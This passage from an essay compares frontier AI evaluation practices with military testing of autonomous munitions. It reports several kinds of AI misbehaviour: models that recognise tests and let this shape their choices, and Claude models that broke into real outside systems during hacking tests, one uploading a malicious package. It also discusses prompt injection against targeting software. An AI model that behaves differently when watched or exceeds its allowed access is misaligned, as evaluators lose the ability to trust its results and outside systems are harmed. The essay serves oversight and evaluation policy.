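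| Thresholds | Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons describes an ability and has no number | Excalibur had to land within 10 metres of its target |
| Retesting after updates | Anthropic published cards for new models on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September | DOT&E reported separately on two versions of Excalibur |
| Incident reports | Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September 2026 | The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 |

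Some of these differences come from the technology, since flying the munition costs far more than querying a model on a server. But testers could attack the munition's target recognition model on a computer as often as evaluators attack Claude.

The thresholds differ for a better reason. Testers can measure how far a shell lands from its target, but there is no agreed unit for how well an AI model can replace a specialist in biological weapons. The rate at which a munition attacks civilian lorries is much more like the shell's distance from its target, so the Pentagon has less excuse than Anthropic for not setting a limit.

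### What frontier evaluators do better

SecureBio's work took 18 days from first access to final report, including a correction and another test. GAO has asked the Pentagon for repeated rounds of this kind. SecureBio's finding also shows why evaluators rerun old tests on new versions. Earlier models had refused the same requests with the filters off, but the new version had lost that safeguard. The retrained munition that rejected heated decoys but accepted more lorries had the same kind of fault.

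Companies also publish unfavorable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated. Readers can compare that result with the cards for earlier models, whereas nobody outside the Pentagon can compare two versions of a munition in this way.

In autumn 2026, both companies also began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and that it wants them to understand its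 systems as well as it does.

OpenAI followed with four organisations in November:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
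- Transluce will check for six weeks whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The advisers that Wood and Hamilton would place inside defence firms would need similar rules.

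### What weapons testers do better

An AI company can narrow an outside assessor's access, or end it when the agreement runs out. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce may ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic and other companies have promised in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, though a promise is easier to drop than a statute. In weapons testing, by contrast, Hegseth could shrink DOT&E but could not abolish it without Congress.

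Operational testing also has a weapon's intended users try it. Anthropic has its own staff pilot its models and runs some uplift trials, but it may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Skipping them saves effort and is usually sensible, but it resembles a military service's judgment that a retrained munition is close enough to the old one, which can be wrong.

The biggest advantage of weapons testing is that officials who do not work for the manufacturer must approve an autonomous munition, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI approve their own products and earn revenue from releasing them. But outside approval is no use if the officials ignore the evidence, as the Army did with the Patriot's identification system.

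### Which weaknesses matter for an image recogniser

#### Control over scope and publication

METR's access at Anthropic led to a public report within weeks, but the report was incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

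OpenAI's terms are tighter in some respects. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its agreement gives it access to at least one. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

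This weakness matters just as much in munitions testing, because a manufacturer that chooses the decoys, or a service that withholds the results on lorries, can make any recogniser look good.

#### Models that recognise tests

A general-purpose model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, a judging model classified 43% of test transcripts as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a good result could mean that the model behaves well in general or only when it suspects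 a test.

The munition's recogniser has no concept of being tested and no incentive to pass. Its results will still overstate its performance elsewhere if it relies on something found only on the range, such as white posts beside the firing lane. Testers can address this by moving the posts or flying the munition somewhere else. This remedy is less dependable with Claude, because a more capable model may detect from other clues that the new setting is also a test.

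#### Tests that reached the real world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

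Anthropic later became less sure of its own assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

OpenAI had an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. Catching such problems early is one of the main reasons for putting assessors inside a company.

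An image recogniser only produces labels and scores, so it cannot break into anything. A half-trained version on a developer's computer is also harmless, so testers lose little by concentrating on the version that will fly. But testers at Anthropic overestimated how well they had isolated their tests, and range staff can make the same mistake with a munition. If they send the munition a false satellite signal, they need a way to keep it on the range without relying on satellite navigation.

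### General-purpose models in weapons

The distinction between the two kinds of system disappears when an army puts a general-purpose model into software that reads sensor reports, proposes targets or directs drones. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, though the standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered could fill that gap. An enemy could deceive such software with text as well as physical decoys. A forged report of moving launchers, or an instruction hidden in a captured document, might change the target the software proposes even if the image recogniser labelled every vehicle correctly.

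Weapons testers would therefore have to use prompt-injection tests from the AI companies. They would also face the same problem of test recognition. If an army tells the software that all strikes in an exercise are simulated, but somebody has left a live weapon connected, the software might ignore signs that a strike is real, as Claude ignored signs that its targets were real.

#### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

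In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who decides whether a model is fit for this work. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes the collapse of a $200 million contract. Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

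In a February statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle, but argued mainly that frontier models were not reliable enough to control them. Some of the company's later test results support this. The card for Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. This would be dangerous in a weapon that fires when its confidence passes a threshold. The four break-ins also happened because models misjudged their situation and carried on with the task.

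The Pentagon could reasonably reply that Anthropic tests Claude for general use and has no access to the military's best data on enemy decoys. A model too unreliable to search a town might do well at a narrow task, such as sorting radar tracks over open sea. The Pentagon has testers, lawyers and senior officials whose job is to determine whether it does, and Directive 3000.09 would require senior review of most such weapons.

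Its argument about authority is even stronger. Officials who answer to Congress should decide which lawful weapons the armed forces use, and a commander cannot depend on a supplier that might object during a war. But the right to decide how to use a product does not include the right to force anyone to sell it, and a lawful use may still be unreliable.

The courts have divided on what the Pentagon could do in response. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, but not to punish the company through measures that reached well beyond the contract (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a supply-chain-risk designation (ABC News, *Federal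 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). That court does not hear appeals from California, so it was not reviewing Lin's decision. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label, that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was considering its options.

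Neither court had to determine whether Claude could be trusted with a weapon, and the appeals ruling may make that harder to determine. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, argues that the decision leaves contractors unsure what could get them labelled a risk. A supplier worried about that label has a reason to withhold information that testers need about its model's weaknesses.

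A better arrangement would treat the supplier's warning as evidence. The company would hand over its test results and a version of the model without safeguards, and the Pentagon's red team would attack that version in its intended role. Senior officials would then decide based on the results, though the company could still refuse to sell.

### What could transfer despite secrecy

The cycle of attack, correction and retest is the easiest practice to copy, because all of it can be done in secret. But the armed forces would have to do without the help that AI companies get from the public. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find flaws, and anyone with an account can attack a released model. Only people with security clearances could attack the munition, so its red team would be smaller and would probably think of fewer tricks.

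Embedded assessors could also work if they had clearances, but the service buying the weapon should not choose them or set their questions. METR (2026) used a method that suits secret work when it reviewed a report on whether Claude might sabotage its developer's work. It read Anthropic's unredacted text and judged the scope of the redactions and the company's reasons for them. A cleared assessor could do the same for the munition and, without naming any decoys, tell the public whether the hidden results supported the decision to field it.

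Assessors could also examine several weapons at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The Pentagon could test competing munitions against the same field of decoys, which would stop manufacturers from preparing for an easier field.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents. This division fits weapons well, and a classified equivalent of a system card should cover all three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers a possible layout. It sets out numbered claims with the support for each, much as an assurance case does, and then lists ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than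 the company believes.

For the munition, such a card might contain the following:

| Entry | Classified version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Software version, targets, terrain and weather | Type of weapon and the dates of its senior and legal reviews |
| Claims | Each claim, with the evidence for and against it | The claims alone |
| Errors | Rates for each decoy and kind of terrain, with attacks on civilian vehicles counted separately | Whether the weapon met limits that officials set before testing |
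| Red team | The decoys that worked, and the team's budget and access to the model | How many people took part and for how long |
| Navigation | The largest position error under spoofing | Whether testers tried spoofing |
| Gaps | Every condition that nobody tested | Nothing, since the list would tell an enemy where to look |
| Updates | Results of the same fixed tests for each version | The number of versions since approval |
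| Incidents | Each known wrong strike and its cause | A yearly count |
| Outside assessment | The assessors' full findings | Whether they agreed with the decision, and what they could not publish |

Senior officials, legal reviewers and the armed services committees in Congress would read the classified version. Commanders would need a shorter version listing the approved conditions and the decoys that still fool the weapon. The programme office could draft most of the entries, because it has the data, but the assessors should write the last entry and send it to Congress without the programme's approval.
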